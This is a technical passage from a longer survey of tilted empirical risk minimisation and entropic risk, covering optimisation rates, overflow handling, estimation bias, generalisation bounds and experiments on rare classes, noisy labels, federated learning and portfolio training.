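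Choosing ρ to balance them gives an error proportional to K^(−1/4), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. This theoretical rate is slower than those of both large batches and SCENT. The bound has no explicit exponential, but it depends on κ, which can be as large as about exp(Δ)/4 if t × loss has a range of Δ. The method's stability in experiments is therefore a stronger argument for it than this rate.

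#### The experiments

Gladin and colleagues first compared softplus with within-batch weighting by fitting a linear model to 20,640 California house prices. They used t values of 0.2, 1 and 5 and batch sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000, and tuned the learning rate for each combination. They then measured the exact entropic risk after 50 epochs (passes over the data). The two methods performed about equally with batches of 1,000, but softplus was usually better with smaller batches. Setting ρ to 0.001 gave the best compromise between accuracy and speed.

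At t = 5, neither method did well with batches of 10 or 100. With ρ = 0.00001, softplus reached objectives of 19.2 ± 9.6 and 17.5 ± 6.6 across ten runs. This is unsurprising, because with 20,640 examples R_5 is within 2.0 of the largest squared error, so both methods were using small batches to minimise something very close to the worst error in the dataset.

The gains were clearer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 25% of the labels corrupted. Here the adversary could also move images, subject to a penalty, before reweighting them. The competing method dropped the logarithm and minimised the average exponential. The table gives the final objective, where lower is better, for transport penalties of 0.2, 1 and 5.

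| Order t | Average exponential | Softplus with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79, 1.78, 1.77 | 1.35, 1.28, 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.33, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.21, 0.12, 0.26 |

Softplus with ρ = 0.01 gave the best results in eight of the nine settings. With ρ = 1, it reached only 4.76 to 6.04 at t = 5 because the approximation was too crude. In one illustrated run at t = 1, softplus with ρ = 0.1 worked with a learning rate of 0.01, while the average exponential diverged at 0.001 and needed 0.0001.

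Gladin and colleagues trained an income predictor mostly on Californians and tested it mostly on people from a poorer state, using t = 0.2 and batches of 10. Compared with within-batch weighting, softplus with ρ = 0.1 reduced the overall root-mean-square error from 61,700 to 60,300, and from 75,800 to 74,700 for the racial group with the largest error. An epoch took 99 seconds with softplus and 92 with within-batch weighting. A lower objective did not always mean a better model, since the ρ with the lowest objective gave an overall error of 62,100, slightly worse than within-batch weighting.

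With 85% of the MNIST labels corrupted, softplus improved accuracy on the hardest class from 3% to 7% but lowered overall accuracy from 41% to 34%. These figures are the best test results over all nine settings, chosen separately for each measure, so they probably overstate what either method would achieve with settings chosen in advance.

### What a large t costs

Even with exact gradients, a larger t slows training. The curvature of R_t includes t times the tilted variance of the examples' gradients, so the largest safe learning rate falls roughly as 1/t. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Li and colleagues prove that each full-data step multiplies the remaining error by at most

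1 − β_min/(β_max + L²t)

where β_min and β_max bound the curvature of the individual losses and L bounds their gradients. If all three equal 1, the error at least halves at every step when t = 1. When t = 99, the guarantee is only a 1% reduction per step, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 230 steps instead of four.

Minibatches make the worst-case bounds far worse. For batches of one example, Li and colleagues prove bounds containing the factor exp(2t × range of losses) for strongly convex problems and exp(t × range) for general smooth ones. If t × range is 10, the first factor is about 485 million. *LongTails* (2026), a paper on automated research in optimisation, lists newer bounds for the problem that SCENT addresses. These also combine a 1/ε² rate with factors exponential in the range of t × loss, so the rate alone is a poor guide to training at large t.

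In practice, Li and colleagues found that convergence slowed as t rose, but not exponentially. They tested several values of t up to 200 on fair principal component analysis, which compresses data while keeping the reconstruction error similar across groups. They suggest that the exponential factors may come from their proof technique. Across all their applications, training took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training.

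The test was mild because a normaliser over only two groups is easy to compute. Sampling becomes difficult when a tiny fraction of examples supplies most of Z. On a finite dataset, κ cannot exceed N, so it cannot keep growing exponentially with t, but this limit is high when N is large. If one example in a million supplies almost all of Z, batches of 1,000 include it only once every thousand steps on average.

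### Overflow

Exponentials also exceed the range of floating-point numbers. exp(t × loss) overflows when t × loss passes about 88.7 in single precision or 709.8 in double precision. Gladin and colleagues give an example that corresponds to t = 100, where a value of 0.89 overflows in single precision and 7.1 overflows in double. A language model's loss summed over 500 tokens can easily reach 1,000, which overflows in double precision even at t = 1.

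The standard remedy subtracts the largest loss M before taking exponentials:

R_t = M + (1/t) log E[exp(t × (loss − M))]

This is an exact identity. Every exponent is zero or negative, and at least one of the exponentials equals 1, so the sum cannot overflow or round to zero. Very small terms may round to zero, but they would not have visibly changed the sum. The same subtraction works for the weights within a batch.

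A running normaliser can also overflow between batches. To prevent this, the program should store R̂ instead of exp(t × R̂), as Li and colleagues do, and combine R̂ and R_B by subtracting the larger from both before exponentiating. In the softplus objective, log(1 + ρ exp(u)) is almost equal to u + log ρ for large u, so a program can switch to that expression before the exponential overflows.

Even in a numerically stable program, the gradient will depend almost entirely on one example if that example has 99% of the tilted weight. The effective sample size of each batch is therefore worth recording during training. A value near 1 means that t or the batch size needs to change. A high value is less informative, because a batch that happens to contain none of the rare high-loss examples will also have a high effective sample size.

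## Estimating the entropic risk from a finite sample

Minimising R_t perfectly on the training set does not ensure that the training set's R_t is close to the population's, or that the model has a low average loss on new examples. The guarantees for average loss are much stronger than those for R_t, because a few examples missing from the sample can determine the population's R_t.

### Why the sample value is too low

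A training set is one batch from the population, so its R_t is too low on average, for the same reason as a minibatch's. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that the shortfall can persist in samples of reasonable size. In its insurance example, losses follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4, and R_2 is about 3.27. Estimates from samples of 500 are still significantly too low.

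A rare event makes the problem easier to see. Suppose the loss is 10 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. At t = 1,

R_1 = log(0.999 + 0.001 × exp(10)) ≈ 3.14

A sample of 500 does not contain the event with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%, and then gives R_1 = 0. If the event occurs once, the sample value is 3.81, and further occurrences raise it more, so no sample of this size gives a value near the true value of 3.14. The average over all samples is about 1.57, half the true value.

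Raising t does not help, because a sample without the event still gives an estimate of zero, even though the true R_2 is about 6.55. A larger sample reduces the error. With 100,000 examples, the event occurs about 100 times, give or take 10, which puts the estimate of R_1 within about 0.1 of its true value.

The error also affects which model training selects. A model with a loss of 1 on every example has R_1 = 1, much better than the 3.14 of the model with the rare failure. But in 61% of samples of 500, the model with the rare failure appears to have zero risk, so training selects it. The more models there are to choose from, the more likely it is that at least one looks good only because the sample missed its failures. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

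*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a sample of N ≥ 2 examples has at least a 25% chance of missing an event whose probability is at most 1/N. If an event of probability 1/N has loss M and all other losses are non-negative, R_t is at least M − (log N)/t. For M = 10 and N = 500, this lower bound is 3.79 at t = 1 and 9.38 at t = 10. Any method that gives an upper bound on R_t with more than 75% confidence must therefore sometimes give a value of at least M − (log N)/t even when the sample contains only small losses. Without a limit on the loss or some other assumption about its tail, the data cannot provide a finite upper bound.

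### Heavy tails and infinite risk

For exponentially distributed losses with mean 1, the earlier example in which R_t is infinite from t = 1,

R_t = −log(1 − t)/t for t below 1

This is 1.39 at t = 0.5 and 2.56 at t = 0.9. An ordinary classifier's logarithmic loss has exactly this distribution if the probability it gives to the correct answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Estimation becomes difficult well before R_t becomes infinite. The variance of exp(t × loss) is finite only for t below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the error in the sample average of the exponentials shrinks roughly as N^(t−1) instead of 1/√N. At t = 0.9, reducing the error tenfold takes about ten billion times as many examples. Sadana and colleagues exclude this range by assuming that exp(t × loss) has finite variance. They also point out that the exponential of a Gaussian loss is log-normal, so it has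 heavy tails even though the loss itself has light ones.

Power-law losses are worse. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−3) for x above 1. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is finite, but R_t is infinite for every positive t, because exp(t × x) grows faster than any power of x.

A finite sample still gives a finite value. The largest of a thousand such losses is typically about 11, so the sample R_1 lies between about 4 and 11. For a million losses, the largest is typically about 113, and R_1 lies between about 99 and 113. Either value could be mistaken for a reasonable estimate. The average loss, by contrast, settles near 1.5. A practitioner can check for this problem by computing R_t on progressively larger subsets of the data. If R_t keeps rising with the largest loss, it is not a usable estimate of any population quantity.

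### Corrections for the bias

Sadana and colleagues compare several corrections. One adds a term based on the sample variance of the exponentials:

(1/(tN)) × variance of exp(t × loss) / (mean of exp(t × loss))²

Another correction is leave-one-out validation, which uses the formula given earlier for SCENT, the one that minimises over c. For each example, it finds the best c from the other examples and evaluates the formula with that c on the example left out. It then averages the results. This estimate is too high on average. The table shows both corrections on samples of 500 from the rare-event distribution, where the true R_1 is 3.14.

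| Occurrences of the event | Probability | Sample R_1 | With variance term | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.81 | 4.76 | 46.9 |
| 2 | 8% | 4.49 | 4.98 | 5.45 |

The variance and leave-one-out corrections both leave the estimate at zero when it is too low and raise it when it is already too high. The variance correction adds at most 1/t. The leave-one-out corrected estimate averages about 14.7 over all samples, which is above the largest possible loss, even though it is zero in most of them.

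The same pattern appears in Sadana and colleagues' simulation of three investment projects, with t = 3 and 10,000 observations per sample. The leave-one-out estimate was too high on average but below the true risk in over 75% of samples. The standard estimators, including the variance correction, significantly underestimated the risk of the two larger projects. These estimators included the median-of-means method, which splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the blocks' R_t. This method is designed to resist outliers, so it is unsuitable when outliers account for most of the risk.

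Their own method fits a distribution to the observed losses and draws many samples of size N from it. The fitted distribution's R_t is known exactly, so the simulation shows how much a sample of that size typically underestimates it. The method then adds the median shortfall to the original estimate. A maximum-likelihood fit gave too small a correction because it captured the tail poorly. Fitting the distribution of R_t across subsets of the data reduced the bias considerably. Fitting the largest loss in each subset produced estimates that were too high, which may be acceptable to an insurer setting a premium. These methods extrapolate from observed losses, so they cannot correct a sample that contains only zeros.

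Sadana and colleagues also consider training against an adversary that moves examples to new inputs. For unbounded losses that grow with the input, limiting only the average distance moved leaves the worst-case R_t infinite, because the adversary can move a tiny fraction of the probability very far. They instead limit how far each example can move, which keeps the worst case finite.

### Clipping losses and capping weights

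Clipping every loss above M to M makes R_t finite, but the result can depend mainly on M. For exponential losses with mean 1 at t = 2, clipping at 10 gives R_2 of about 5.35 and clipping at 20 gives about 10.35. Clipping also gives examples with losses above M a gradient of zero, so training stops improving the model on the examples with the highest losses.

A gentler option for logarithmic loss is to mix the model's predictions with a small uniform probability. With ten classes and 1% of the prediction spread evenly over them, the correct class always gets at least 0.1%, so the loss cannot exceed 6.9. The gradient on a bad example is small but not zero. Neither method helps with an event the sample misses, as in the rare-event example, where the loss was already limited to 10.

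Capping the weights, as CVaR and the Safe KL divergence do, keeps the loss itself unchanged. For losses between 0 and 1, Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove that the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by at most an amount of order

√(sample CVaR × K/(αn)) + K/(αn)

Here n is the number of training examples, αn is the number in the worst fraction α, and K is a logarithmic term plus a measure of how far the choice of model departs from a prior fixed before seeing the data. The bound contains no exponential. Mhammedi and colleagues extend their concentration results to unbounded losses with Gaussian-like or exponential tails. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) covers a wider family of risk measures, with an error proportional to 1/α and to 1/√n.

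In the rare-event example, CVaR at α = 0.01 is 1.0, but a sample that misses the event gives an estimate of zero. The cap limits this error by reducing protection against rare events.

### Guarantees for the entropic risk

For losses between 0 and M, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, prove a bound for positive t. For one model chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true R_t exceeds the sample R_t by at most

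((exp(tM) − 1)/t) × √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

As t goes to zero, the first factor approaches M, which gives the standard bound for the average loss. The table shows how much the bound grows with t × M.

| t × M | Error bound relative to the average loss | Examples needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1.72 times | 3 times |
| 5 | 29 times | 870 times |
| 10 | 2,200 times | 4.9 million times |

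In the rare-event example, this bound requires nearly 900 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence, although 100,000 usually give an error of about 0.1. The bound is loose because it uses the range of the exponentials but not their variance. Some exponential dependence on tM is still unavoidable, because an event with loss M and probability exp(−tM) adds about 1 to the average exponential, and a sample needs on the order of exp(tM) examples to include it.

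Training chooses among many models, so a useful guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, prove one using the Rademacher average, which measures how closely the losses of some model in the set can match random plus and minus signs. A richer set of models has a higher Rademacher average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between true and sample R_t for every model is at most

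exp(tM) × (2 × Rademacher average + M × (2 + √log(2/δ))/√n)

Lee and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to minimise CVaR within batches of 100. After about 40 epochs, its CVaR on test images became worse than that of a classifier trained in the ordinary way. Penalising the standard deviation of the losses in each batch gave similar or better test CVaR at its best epoch, and a steadier learning curve. The experiment did not include the entropic risk, but it shows that minimising a tail measure on the training set can make that measure worse on new data.

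### Average loss after tilted training

The average loss on new data has a guarantee without the exponential factor. Let U be the largest gap, over all models, between a model's true average loss and its average on the training set. For losses between 0 and M, the earlier guarantee from Hoeffding's lemma puts the trained model's sample average within t × M²/8 of the lowest possible. Replacing sample averages with true ones adds at most U for the trained model and U for the model with the lowest true average:

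true average of the trained model ≤ lowest true average + t × M²/8 + 2U

The sampling error 2U is the same as for ordinary training. More data reduces U but not t × M²/8, which comes from minimising a different objective.

Lee and colleagues prove a related bound in which the extra term for tilting is exp(tM)/2 times the standard deviation of the loss of the model with the lowest average loss. If some model has almost no loss on every example, both the standard deviation and the extra term are close to zero. This may describe a large network on clean data, but not a problem where every model must make some large errors. In Aminian and colleagues' bounded-loss result, the extra term is (exp(tM) − 1)²/(8t). At t × M = 5, this is more than 500 × M, whereas Hoeffding's lemma gives 0.625 × M.

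#### Unbounded losses with negative t

Aminian and colleagues' main results concern negative t, which gives less weight to high losses. They assume that losses are non-negative and that, for some ε between 0 and 1 and some constant B, every model satisfies

E[loss^(1+ε)] ≤ B^(1+ε)

With ε = 1, this requires a finite second moment. Smaller values of ε allow heavier tails. They then split the gap between the true average loss and the sample R_t into two parts:

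- The true average exceeds the true R_t by at most |t|^ε × B^(1+ε).
- The true R_t differs from the sample R_t because of sampling error. For negative t, every exp(t × loss) lies between 0 and 1, however large the loss, so a standard inequality for bounded quantities applies. The average exponential is also at least exp(−|t|B), which keeps the logarithm away from its steep region near zero.

A smaller |t| reduces the first part but can increase the bound on the second. Setting |t| proportional to n^(−1/(1+ε)) balances them and gives a total error of order n^(−ε/(1+ε)). This is 1/√n for ε = 1 and n^(−1/3) for ε = 0.5. The theorem covers a finite set of models and requires a minimum sample size.

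The rate applies only if t moves towards zero as the dataset grows. With ε = 1 and a million examples, |t| is on the order of 0.001, so the objective is almost the ordinary average. *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) proves the same rate for the ordinary average under the same kind of moment condition, so the rate is not evidence that tilting beats averaging on clean data. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) also uses the ordinary average and gives a bound for infinite sets of models.

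Negative t has a clearer advantage when the training data contain outliers. Aminian and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the total variation distance between the clean and contaminated distributions, and propose choosing the t that minimises the bound. They tested this on logistic regression with 1,000 clean examples and about 350 Gaussian outliers. The true average loss was 0.30 with ordinary training, 0.20 with the t from the bound and 0.16 with the best t from a grid search. However, they used the clean data to calculate one of the bound's constants, and a practitioner who could separate the clean data would probably train on them instead.

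#### Why the proof fails for positive t

The proof doesn't work for positive t because it needs an upper limit on exp(t × loss), which exists only when t is negative. The power-law example above satisfies the moment condition with ε = 1. At t = −1, each example contributes at most 1 to the sum of exponentials, but at t = 1 the true R_t is infinite. Therefore, no bound on a moment of the loss can guarantee that R_t can be estimated accurately from a sample at a fixed positive t. That guarantee requires a stronger assumption, such as a finite E[exp(t × loss)], and a useful error rate requires an even stronger one.

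Aminian and colleagues list the case of positive t and unbounded losses as an open problem. A guarantee for the average loss is still possible if t shrinks fast enough to keep t times the largest sample loss small. But the tilted weights would then be nearly equal, so training would give high-loss examples little extra weight.

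## Experiments on rare classes, unequal groups and noisy labels

The sampling guarantees for positive t are weak, so the case for tilted training rests mostly on experiments. Li and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, testing TERM against ordinary training and specialised methods on ten applications. Positive t helped when the high losses came from neglected groups or rare classes, but the results were less favourable when they came from wrong labels.

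### Tilting by group

A tilt can apply to groups of examples instead of single examples. The group version averages the loss within each group, then computes R_t over those averages, counting each group in proportion to its size. All examples in a group then get the same weight. One extreme example raises the weight of its whole group slightly, whereas it could take most of the total weight if the tilt applied to single examples. The drawback is that each example needs a known group.

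In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Li and colleagues used data from 23 vehicle sensors, treated each sensor as a group, and trained a linear classifier with t = 0.1. The baseline, FedAvg, averages the devices' model updates.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of devices | Standard deviation across devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.853 | 0.421 | 0.173 |
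| TERM, t = 0.1 | 0.853 | 0.707 | 0.061 |

The worst tenth is only two or three sensors. If every sensor counts equally in the average, the others must have lost about three percentage points each for the average to stay the same. q-FFL, an earlier method designed for fair federated learning, reached 0.704 on the worst tenth, so TERM matched it but did not clearly beat it.

The 2023 paper added an experiment on meta-learning, which looks for a starting model that can adapt to a new task from a few examples. Each of the 5,000 training tasks was to fit a different sine wave. The standard method, MAML, minimises the average loss after adaptation. Tilting across tasks with t = 2 cut the largest error on new tasks from 19.1 to 13.6, and the mean error from 1.23 to 1.14. A variant of MAML that minimises the loss on the worst task still had a higher largest error than tilting, at 14.3. Li and colleagues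 attribute this to the difficulty of solving a minimax problem over so many tasks.

They also applied the tilted objective to principal component analysis, using two groups of borrowers with different levels of education. At t = 200 the two groups' reconstruction losses were almost identical, as in earlier minimax work. At t = 10 the gap narrowed less.

### Rare classes

Li and colleagues' most informative experiment on rare classes uses a dataset on where an HIV-1 enzyme cuts proteins, with four common-class examples for every rare one. They compared TERM with ordinary training and with Duchi and Namkoong's robust method, which trains against a chi-square ball. For the two competing methods, they also adjusted the decision threshold, the predicted probability at which a classifier switches from one class to the other, so that rare-class accuracy on validation data matched TERM's at t = 50.

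| Method | Rare class | Common class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.822 | 0.966 | 0.934 |
| TERM, t = 0.1 | 0.840 | 0.964 | 0.937 |
| TERM, t = 50 | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.924 |
| Ordinary training, threshold moved to 0.26 | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Chi-square method, threshold moved to 0.49 | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.924 |

The large tilt gained 9.5 points on the rare class and lost 4.1 on the common one. Moving the threshold of the ordinary model achieved nearly the same result, with overall accuracy 0.7 points lower. TERM needs no hyperparameter for the threshold, which Li and colleagues count as an advantage, but it does need one for the tilt, t. Each new value of t requires another training run, while a threshold can be changed after training.

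Tilting can have effects that changing the classification threshold cannot reproduce. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* trained linear classifiers on a synthetic stream in which 10% of the points belonged to the rare class. Classifiers trained with t = 0.2 found more of the rare points and raised more false alarms, as a lower threshold would. But at some false-alarm rates, they also found more rare points than ordinarily trained classifiers did at any threshold with the same rate.

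The closest thing to an independent replication is *Tilted Cross-Entropy (TCE)* by Szabó, Jamali-Rad and Mannava (2021). They trained a network to assign every pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes, such as road, wall or train. Because minimising the tilted loss directly could cause convergence problems, they instead drew a class at random, with probability equal to its tilted weight, and trained on images containing that class. They scored each class by the overlap between its predicted and true regions, as a percentage of the regions' combined area.

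| Classes | Ordinary training | Focal loss | Tilted, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (the worst class) | 48.46 | 49.11 | 53.47 |
| Train | 53.66 | 79.55 | 79.32 |
| Mean of the five weakest classes | 57.69 | 63.86 | 64.29 |
| Fence | 62.23 | 60.75 | 59.25 |
| Bus | 71.53 | 85.02 | 66.05 |

The five weakest classes gained 6.6 points on average, but trains alone account for 5.1 of those points. Focal loss, an older method that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right, did equally well on trains and much better on buses, but on walls it gained less than one point while the tilt gained five. Szabó and colleagues quote published results for an ordinary model with a stronger feature-extracting network, which scored 57.26 on walls and 80.90 on trains. A better network can therefore improve the weakest classes as much as a tilt does. Because Szabó and colleagues report no error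 bars, we can't easily tell how much of the variation between classes is chance.

Storing the adversary's weights also works on rare classes. Feoktistov and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into two and removed some images from one. Over 20 runs, their ALSO algorithm beat ordinary training and other robust methods. The difference was clearest when one class was at least 30 times the size of the other. Reweighting sometimes has less effect than this on a large classifier, and it can leave the trained model unchanged.

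### When the highest losses are labelling errors

A good model will have a high loss on a cat photograph labelled "dog". Positive t gives such an example more weight, and the model can reduce the loss only by learning the wrong label. A rare but correctly labelled example can have the same loss, so weighting by loss alone cannot distinguish the two. This is the main objection to tilted training on real data, and it applies to every method that emphasises high losses.

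*DORO* (2021) tested the objection on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Two DRO methods performed poorly and erratically on the original data. Removing suspected outliers made them accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data then barely affected ordinary training but badly damaged both DRO methods. Their average and worst-group accuracies jumped up and down while the training and test losses fell steadily, so optimisation had not failed. These methods did not use entropic risk, but there is no reason to expect it to do better, since a tilt has no fixed cap on the weight of a mislabelled example.

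As a remedy, *DORO* discards a fixed fraction of the highest-loss examples before applying the robust objective. This improved performance and stability on the original data. *Contextures* (2025), which retells the experiment, cautions that some of the removed examples may not have been outliers. Discarding high-loss examples may therefore also remove some of the rare cases that robust training is supposed to protect.

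Li and colleagues found an even sharper reversal on the HIV-1 data. They reduced the rare class to one example for every 20 common ones, then reshuffled the labels of 30% of the examples. With clean labels, the chi-square method had raised accuracy on the rare class from 0.503 to 0.622. With noisy labels, its accuracy on that class was 0.051, compared with 0.240 for ordinary training. Its overall accuracy was 0.792. If the test set kept the original one-to-four ratio, a model that always predicted the common class would score about the same.

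Reshuffling 30% of the labels adds much more noise to the rare class than to the common one. The number of rare labels stays the same, but nearly all of the reshuffled rare labels land on common examples. About 29% of the rare labels are then wrong, compared with 1.4% of the common labels.

### A positive tilt across classes and a negative one within them

*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) also blames outliers for poor and unstable DRO training, and notes that a negative parameter in the KL version can withstand corrupted data. A negative t on its own, however, would give less weight to rare classes. In Li and colleagues' two-level objective, t is the order across groups and τ the order within them:

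J = (1/t) log[ sum over groups g of (n_g/N) × exp(t × R_τ(g)) ]

R_τ(g) = (1/τ) log[ average over examples in g of exp(τ × loss) ]

A group g with n_g examples has weight proportional to n_g × exp(t × R_τ(g)), and its examples share that weight in proportion to exp(τ × loss). This is the ordinary tilt by example when τ = t, and it becomes the tilt by group as τ goes to zero.

Suppose a common class has 99 examples with a loss of 0.1 each and one mislabelled example with a loss of 4, while a rare class has five examples with a loss of 1 each. The table shows what share of the total weight goes to the five rare examples and to the mislabelled one.

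| Objective | Rare class | Mislabelled example |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Tilt by example, t = 2 | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| Tilt by class, t = 2 | 21.9% | 0.8% |
| Two levels, t = 2 and τ = −2 | 23.0% | less than 0.001% |

Tilting by example gives the rare class less weight than ordinary training does, because the mislabelled example receives almost all of the weight. Tilting by class avoids this, and the negative τ then removes nearly all of the wrong label's remaining influence.

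On the HIV-1 data with one rare example for every 20 common ones, Li and colleagues set t = 50 across classes and, for the noisy labels, τ = −2 within each class.

| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Rare class, 30% noise | Overall, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.503 | 0.240 | 0.831 |
| CVaR | 0.621 | 0.252 | 0.834 |
| Chi-square method | 0.622 | 0.051 | 0.792 |
| Focal loss | 0.806 | 0.565 | 0.890 |
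| HAR | 0.817 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| TERM | 0.836 | 0.778 | 0.900 |

Noise lowered TERM's score on the rare class by only six points, compared with 26 for ordinary training. HAR, a method for data that are both noisy and imbalanced, did slightly better than TERM on the rare class but worse overall. It limits how sharply the model's output can change and adapts that limit to the data.

In another version of the experiment, the noise came from three of ten simulated annotators, who labelled at random. Tilting across annotators and classes raised TERM's accuracy on the rare class to 0.806. Tilting across annotators requires a record of who labelled each example, which many datasets don't have.

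#### Random noise

The negative tilt also worked on its own when Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with t = −2 on CIFAR-10, after replacing some of the labels at random. An oracle trained only on the correctly labelled examples shows the best result they could hope for.

| Labels replaced | Ordinary training | TERM, t = −2 | Best competing method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.828 |
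| 40% | 0.719 | 0.768 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| 80% | 0.284 | 0.455 | 0.433 | 0.792 |

At 40% noise, the tilt recovered about half of the accuracy that ordinary training lost. At 80% it recovered a third.

The gains were larger when the bad data came in groups. With 100 simulated annotators, of whom 80 labelled at random and 20 were always right, training with a negative tilt across annotators matched the oracle's accuracy of about 0.825. An annotator who guesses has a high average loss over many examples, which is much stronger evidence of error than one high loss.

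Negative t also reduces the effect of large recording errors. Li and colleagues corrupted five of the 100 training examples in a house-price dataset, multiplying their features by 100 and their prices by 10,000. The test error of ordinary regression rose from 0.77 to 239, while TERM's stayed at 0.75.

#### Structured noise

All of these errors were random or extreme. In a synthetic regression problem whose outliers had their own structure, Li and colleagues found that the negative tilt failed to fit the clean data at 40% and 80% noise.

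The next experiment used a harder version of CIFAR-10, from the paper that introduced HAR. This version exchanges 40% of the labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and keeps only a tenth of the training data for the four affected classes. TERM used both tilts, raising t gradually to 3 across classes and lowering τ to −2 within them.

| Method | Noisy, rare classes | Clean, common classes |
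|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.529 | 0.944 |
| TERM, two levels | 0.585 | 0.913 |
| HAR | 0.635 | 0.943 |

TERM gained 5.6 points on the rare classes but lost 3.1 on the common ones. HAR gained nearly twice as much and lost almost nothing, although it trains the model twice and each step takes more computation. With noisy labels, a negative τ suppresses mislabelled examples only while their losses are high. When many similar dogs are labelled as cats, a network can learn the error as if it were a real feature of the class, which lowers the losses on those examples.

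Users of the two-level objective must also know in advance that the labels are noisy and that the noise is roughly random. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen t on a poorly understood dataset can magnify the effect of biased or corrupted data.

### Ordinary tables and personalised models

Feoktistov and colleagues (2025) compared ALSO with AdamW, a standard optimiser for the average loss, on 14 tabular datasets, running each method 15 times. They chose datasets with features that should favour robust training, such as class imbalance, heavy-tailed targets or a shift between training and test data. ALSO had the better mean result on all 14, but mostly by small margins. On six of the eight regression datasets, it reduced the error by less than 0.5%. The largest reduction was 2.3%, on California house prices.

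In the same comparison, RECOVER, which uses the exact tilted weights, did worse than AdamW on 12 of the 14 datasets, tied on one and did better on one. On California house prices, its error was 4% higher. About half of the 12 differences are too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Feoktistov and colleagues argue that exact weights can overfit outliers, as well as reacting too strongly early in training. But RECOVER also lacks AdamW's adaptive step sizes, so the weights may not be the cause.

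In a federated test, it is just as hard to tell how much tilting helped. Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, gave each device its own model and applied the two-level tilt to the classes in that device's data. Average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 85.2%, compared with 82.2% for FedAvg, and accuracy varied less across devices and classes. However, FedAvg has no personal models, so the three-point gain may have little to do with tilting.

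Ditto, an earlier method, is a fairer baseline because Zhang and colleagues prove that it is the same as FedTilt with every tilt set to zero. On MNIST, Ditto was more accurate than FedTilt (99.3% against 98.5%). On CIFAR-10 it reached only 74.2%, well below even FedAvg, which suggests that it trained badly on that dataset. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images, the best tilts for CIFAR-10 were slightly negative at both levels, and FedTilt's lead over FedAvg shrank to 0.3 points.

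### Generative models

Ramezani and Englard applied the entropic risk to flow matching, which trains a generative model to move random points until they are distributed like the data. Training pairs each random point with a data point, and the model learns the velocity along the straight line between them. Points from different pairs can reach the same place at the same time with different velocities. A model trained with squared error learns the average of these velocities, which may represent a rare direction poorly.

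Suppose 90% of the lines through a point have velocity 0 and 10% have velocity 1. Ordinary training gives the average, 0.10, while minimising R_1 at that point gives about 0.18, which is closer to the rare velocity. But it is the average velocity that carries the random points to the correct distribution. Giving more weight to high-loss examples would not improve a network that fitted this average perfectly, so any improvement must come from offsetting errors in an imperfect fit.

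The test used synthetic points in six clusters on a ring. The training schedule raised t from zero to its final value over the first 500 of 20,000 steps.

| Change from ordinary training | t = 0.25 | t = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the spread of the clusters | 31% lower | 47% lower |
| Wasserstein distance from the true angles | 6% lower | 3% higher |

At t = 0.25, the model also put about 8.5% fewer points in the gaps between clusters. Ordinary training was already accurate on this problem, and Ramezani and Englard call the absolute gains modest. They have not tested the method on images, audio or text.

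### A portfolio model

Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2026), in *DeePM*, used a tilt to train a network that trades 50 futures contracts. The training objective rewards a high Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation, over the whole training sample. A second term rewards a high soft minimum of the Sharpe ratios in separate windows of about three months. This soft minimum is −R_t, where each window's loss is the negative of its Sharpe ratio. The adversary therefore reweights periods of history instead of individual trades. The second term is an entropic risk because t is fixed, although the paper describes it as equivalent to optimising EVaR.

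They tested the model on data from 2010 to 2025, after trading costs.

| Second term | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 13.0% |
| t = 1 | 0.85 | 15.5% |
| Chosen t | 0.93 | 16.0% |
| t = 20 | 0.83 | 16.7% |

Removing the term removes the tilt and also makes the objective ignore the separate windows. No model was trained on the plain average of the windows' Sharpe ratios, so we can't tell how much of the 0.25 gain comes from emphasising bad periods. Setting t = 1 already gives 0.85, which suggests that a mild tilt, or perhaps none, would provide much of the gain. The gain is also only about one standard error of either Sharpe ratio, judging by the published t-statistics.

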